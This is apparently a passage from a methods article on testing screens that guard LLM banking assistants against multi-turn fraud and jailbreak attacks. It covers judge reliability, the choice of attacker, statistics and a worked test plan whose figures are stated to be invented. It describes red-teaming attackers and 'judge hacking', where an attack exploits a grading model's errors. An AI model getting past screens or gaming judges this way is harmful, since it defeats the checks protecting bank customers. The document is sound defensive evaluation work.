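In one group, the attacks targeted fictional people, while their legitimate twins asked about famous ones. The drift signal alone scored every attack below every twin, for an AUROC of 0.000, so a detector that reversed the ranking would separate them perfectly. CRA-Net, the trained network, may have learned to do this, since its AUROC on this group was 1.000 when its training included the group and 0.000 when it didn't. A better twin would have a new employee ask about the same fictional colleague for a legitimate reason.

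Testers can check for such flaws by running crude rules before they test any real detector. The rules might count turns, words or names, or use only the opening message. If a rule's AUROC is far from 0.5 in either direction, the test contains a shortcut that a trained detector could also use.

Shortcuts can also come from repeated wording. The original 1,200 sessions contain 9,600 user messages, but only 1,197 are different, and one appears 200 times. Each session went into either the training set or the test set, but the same sentences could still appear in both. A tester can avoid this by dividing the material by template, or by original incident if the cases are real, before generating any variations.

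A test needs both twins and a random sample of ordinary traffic. The false-alarm rate in use has to be estimated from the random sample, not from the share of twins that a screen refuses, because twins are deliberately difficult cases. The test still needs twins because most ordinary traffic is nothing like fraud, so a screen could look good on that traffic alone.

### What counts as a success?

A test must also specify whether it grades only the screen's label or its explanation too. This choice changed the score of the text-only screen that Jiang and colleagues tested by up to 30 points, because the screen sometimes answered "REJECT" without an explanation that recognised the scam. The label alone is enough to block a message, but a scammer can more easily persuade someone to ignore a warning that gives no good reason.

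Jiang and colleagues also tried to grade the screen's reasons. Their *grounding score* is the share of the screen's cited evidence tags that a program had found in the message or the graph. In the replay attack, it averaged 0.97 for the temporal graph and 0.80 for the static graph, and the researchers treat this difference as the main reason to prefer the temporal graph. However, the prompt listed the tags that the program would accept, so a screen could get a perfect score by copying one of them, even if that tag had nothing to do with its decision.

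Many studies use a language model as the judge, and its grades can affect more than the final score. In Fraud-R1, they also determined which models received the next version of a scam. Yang and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with those of human labellers on 50 Chinese and 50 English replies. The judge agreed with the labellers on 70% of the Chinese replies and 76% of the English ones, but on only 44% and 55% in the "next round" category. With so few replies, the true agreement rate for Chinese could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. All the replies came from the first round of the assistant setting, so the check doesn't cover role-play, where the models did worst.

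Agreement can also look high simply because one answer is very common. If 95% of replies are refusals, a judge that labels everything a refusal will agree with people 95% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge in this example gets a κ of 0. In *MultiBreak*, both agreement and κ were especially low when a GPT judge graded replies from a DeepSeek and a Qwen model. Two newer judges also differed by about 30% in the attack success rates that they gave for these models. A difference of that size between two screens would usually look like a major improvement.

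*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with people's labels on 6,642 answers to harmful requests. On a balanced subset, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the many obvious refusals, so the judges may do better across all answers. But the result casts doubt on reported attack success rates, because they count flagged answers as successes. According to the counts in the paper, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, or about 22%.

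A judge is more likely to raise at least one false alarm when an attacker has many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, an attacker who gets 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 tries per request. The paper recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. A reported rate of 60% and a precision of 50% would give a corrected rate of 30%. This corrects for false successes but not for harmful answers the judge missed.

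Using several judges at least shows where they disagree. Owiredu-Ashley had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 grade every answer from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and used the middle score. All three gave at least 4 to each of the four successful attacks. They disagreed most often about whether an answer was a flat refusal or a softer one that acknowledged the subject or offered alternatives. One refusal by GPT-5.2 got a 2 from Gemini and a 1 from the other two judges, and Owiredu-Ashley considers both scores defensible.

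Such disagreement hardly affects a count of successful attacks, but it makes small changes in the average score unreliable. The impression that refusals became firmer over ten rounds rests partly on scores of 1 and 2, where the judges disagreed most. The judges were also the three models under test, so each graded some of its own answers. The pilot was too small to show whether they favoured their own answers.

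More judges do not help if they all make the same mistakes. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests a defence against multi-turn attacks, reports its results under several judges, whose verdicts were only moderately correlated. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A panel of general-purpose judges could therefore agree that a piece of bad financial advice is safe.

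People should check a sample of the grades, preferably without seeing the judge's answer first. For the Conf-Guard experiments, three annotators reviewed the machine labels in a tenth of the attack conversations from three of the six test sets. On average, they agreed with 95.5% of the labels, and all three gave the same answer for 90.4% of turns. But Zhang and colleagues asked them whether each machine label was correct, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

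Where possible, a test should grade what happened rather than what the model wrote. Uchibeke's rule for payment agents depends only on where the money went, so it counts a payment even if the agent warns about fraud while making it.

### Which attacker should the test use?

The same screen can look strong or weak depending on who attacks it. The table compares four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Most useful for | Main weakness |
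|---|---|---|
| Replay of fixed messages | Comparing two screens on the same messages | Later messages may not fit the screen's replies |
| Program with templates | Repeatable tests of a known change of tactic | It can use only the tactics its author foresaw |
| Language model | Trying many tactics on many cases | A weak attacker makes every screen look strong |
| People | Finding tactics that nobody had listed | Tests are expensive, small and dependent on skill |

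A replay gives two screens the same messages, so their decisions cannot differ because one was attacked more skillfully. But the messages can stop making sense when the replies change. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the human attacks from Scale AI against a new chatbot, a person's fourth message might have answered a question the new chatbot never asked. The attackers might have done better if they had been able to react to the new replies.

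A template program removes some of this awkwardness but can hide differences between screens. The program built by Jiang and colleagues could not read the screen's questions, so it sent the same next message whether a question was probing or vague. A test of how well a screen questions people needs an attacker that can read its questions.

Language models can attack a screen on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacking model 13 strategies and 10 topics, but its attacks got past Conf-Guard much less often than attacks written by people, partly because the two sets of attacks were run against different chatbots. A screen tested only against attacks by models could therefore look more secure than it is.

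Attacks by human testers are the closest to real fraud, but they vary with the testers. A test by three office workers during a lunch break is weak evidence of how a model would hold up against an organised group that works on the same bank for months. The report needs to state the testers' pay, their experience and how long they spent.

The report should also state how many messages each attacker can send, whether it can continue after a refusal, and how many times it can start again. Tighter limits greatly reduced some methods' success in MT-JailBench, so any comparison between attackers needs to give them the same number of attempts.

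The report must also state what the attacker can observe. A real fraudster might see the screen's replies but not its risk score. If the attacker also sees a judge model's grades, it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the screen's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this "judge hacking" and warns that an attack that uses the judge's feedback can cause it unintentionally.

### How many cases are enough?

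Suppose that a new screen does better than the old one on the same scams. A *paired permutation test* estimates how easily chance could have produced the difference. For each scam, the tester subtracts the old screen's score from the new screen's. If the new screen made no real difference, each result would have been just as likely to point the other way. A computer therefore flips the sign of each difference at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. The p-value is

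p = (k + 1) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of repetitions and k is the number in which the average was at least as far from zero as the real one. Jiang and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions.

One of the paper's results can be checked by hand. In 80 paired replay sessions, the text-only screen complied with six scams and the temporal-graph screen complied with none. The test flips the signs of the paired differences to see how often the average is as extreme as the observed one. Flipping has no effect on the 74 pairs with a difference of zero, so the average is that extreme only when the other six differences all have the same sign. This happens in two of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, or 3.1%, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.032.

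The calculation treats the six results as independent. But the 80 pairs come from two models that each screened the same two selections of 20 scams, so they involve at most 40 different scams. If the six failures were three scams that each fooled both models, the test should flip each scam's two signs together, which leaves only 2³ = 8 combinations and raises the p-value to 25%. The paper doesn't report which scams caused the failures, so the evidence that graph context reduced unsafe compliance could be much weaker than it looks.

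The evidence for the gain in early refusal is stronger. The p-value for the replay attack was 0.0004, and it would still have been roughly 0.01 if the second model had exactly repeated the first model's results, making the 80 pairs worth only 40 as evidence. Graph context also improved early refusal in the replay in the larger follow-up tests on Qwen.

A common formula shows how much repeated use of the same cases reduces the amount of information:

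effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of results, m is the number of results per case, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same case. With 80 results, two per scam, the effective number of results is 80 if ρ is 0, about 53 if ρ is 0.5, and 40 if ρ is 1. Testing more models shows whether a finding holds for more than one model, but it doesn't increase the number of scams tested.

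Different scams in a test can still be closely related. Fraud-R1's 2,141 base messages, for example, all derive from 146 real cases. A screen that had learned to recognise one tactic, or DeepSeek-R1's writing style, could do well on hundreds of them. A tester can account for messages known to be related by flipping their signs together, but no calculation can make up for a kind of scam that the test leaves out.

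A screen that fails none of its test cases may also still fail in use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 80 cases, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%, so a screen that passed all 80 could still fail about one time in 27. For 40 cases, it falls to 5% when p is about 7.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 cases without a failure.

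The *bootstrap*, a popular method for calculating uncertainty, fails when a test records no false alarms. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the average varies. If every result is zero, every new sample is all zeros too, and the average never varies. Mishra and colleagues used this method for GPT-4o-mini, which had no false alarms on 120 honest sessions, and reported an interval from 0.000 to 0.000. The correct upper limit is about 2.5%, even if the sessions were fully independent. At a bank with 100,000 honest sessions a day, that would allow up to 2,500 wrongful refusals.

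Measuring a low false-alarm rate therefore takes far more honest cases than most studies have. To measure a rate f to within a margin e with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / e².

Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 9,500 honest cases. The 80 honest sessions in the graph experiment were enough to show that a false-alarm rate of 84% was far too high, but too few to show that a rate was acceptably low.

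The shortage also affects comparisons at a fixed false-alarm rate. The two Conf-Guard test sets with human attacks had 89 and 86 honest conversations, so a 5% false-alarm rate meant about four wrongful refusals. Four out of 89 is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues also used the test results to find the 5% point, which is reasonable for comparing detectors but not for predicting how one will perform in use. They recommend setting the target beforehand, based on how much risk the operator can accept.

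The way they divided their data is a good model for other tests. They used one set of honest conversations to build the outlier score, one set of attacks to choose the threshold, a mixed set to select the best version of the detector, and a final set to test it. No conversation appeared in more than one set. Without that separation, a tester who tried 50 versions would probably pick one that scored well on the test by chance.

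Finally, readers need the result for each case to check the totals. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* gives CRA-Net DA's false-alarm rate on ordinary chats, at the threshold from the original wording, as zero in the text but 60% in a table. With the individual scores, a reader could quickly check which figure is right.

### A test plan for a bank's assistant

A bank might have an assistant that can add a payee, change a customer's contact details or send money. A screen reads each session and allows the request, refuses it or asks a question. The main danger is an impostor who has got into a customer's account. The bank wants to know whether a new screen is better than its current one.

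Before the test, the bank writes down what the new screen must achieve. It must let through less fraud than the current screen, by more than chance could explain. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic must also lie entirely below 1%. The bank sets both screens' thresholds using sessions from an earlier month and doesn't change them afterward.

The bank collects 500 fraud cases, each from a different incident, including some in which the first few messages were harmless.

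*Honest cases.* Each fraud case needs a matching honest case of the same length, with the same kind of request. If an impostor with a new phone adds a builder as a payee, the honest case is a real customer with a new phone who adds a builder they have hired. The two cases must differ in at least one fact that the screen can check, such as whether the customer can confirm the request through an old contact address. Otherwise no screen could tell them apart.

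The bank also draws 9,500 ordinary sessions at random, with at most one per customer. It counts a session as honest if nobody reports fraud within 90 days, and staff review every session that either screen refuses. Without this review, a few unreported frauds could noticeably raise a false-alarm rate of less than 1%. Recorded customers cannot answer a new question from the screen, so the bank also has people act out 100 of the twins to measure how often an honest person can recover from a refusal.

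*Attackers.* Each screen faces all 500 frauds twice, once as a replay and once from a language model that reads the screen's replies. Experienced human testers also attack 100 of the cases. If they succeed about 20% of the time, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is wide but still narrow enough to reveal a serious weakness. Every attacker can send eight messages and continue after a refusal. Attackers see the screen's replies but not the risk score or the grades.

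The bank uses four controls to help explain the results. It gives the attacker eight separate sessions with one message each, sends every successful final message to a fresh session, and follows some decisions with a neutral request to reconsider. It also tests a program that refuses everything, which should not get the best score.

A fraud counts as successful if the bank's test system records the payment or the change of details. An honest session counts as a false alarm if the screen refuses at least once or is still asking questions after the eighth turn. Two people separately grade the explanations in 200 refusals, without seeing the judge model's grades.

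The main report then fits in one table. The figures below are invented, and the frauds counted are those the language model attempted. Each row gives the total up to the end of that turn.

| Turn | Fraud let through, current | Fraud let through, new | Ordinary sessions refused, current | Ordinary sessions refused, new | Twins refused, current | Twins refused, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 5% | 6% |
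| 2 | 7.0% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8% | 9% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 10% | 12% |
| 8 | 15.0% | 7.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 12% | 14% |

The new screen wrongly refused 76 of the 9,500 ordinary sessions, or 0.8%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.62% to 0.98%, so the screen just meets the limit. It would have failed at a measured rate of 0.9%, because the interval would have reached about 1.1%.

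The new screen let through 35 frauds and the current one 75, an improvement of eight percentage points. If 50 of the frauds got past only the current screen and 10 got past only the new one, the 95% interval is about 5 to 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. The gap grew from one point at the first turn to eight at the last, and a test of opening messages alone would have missed that growth. Because the totals are cumulative, they can't fall from turn to turn, so the bank would need the fresh-session controls to tell whether the conversation weakened either screen.

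The new screen meets both requirements, but the bank still has to decide whether stopping more fraud justifies refusing more honest customers. If one session in 1,000 is fraudulent, 100,000 sessions contain 100 frauds. The new screen would stop about eight more of these and refuse about 400 more honest customers, or 50 for each extra fraud stopped. Most of the harm would fall on customers like the twins, 14% of whom the new screen refused. A customer with a new phone and a new builder would be far more likely to be refused than the average of 0.8% suggests, so the bank should give such customers a quick way to prove who they are.
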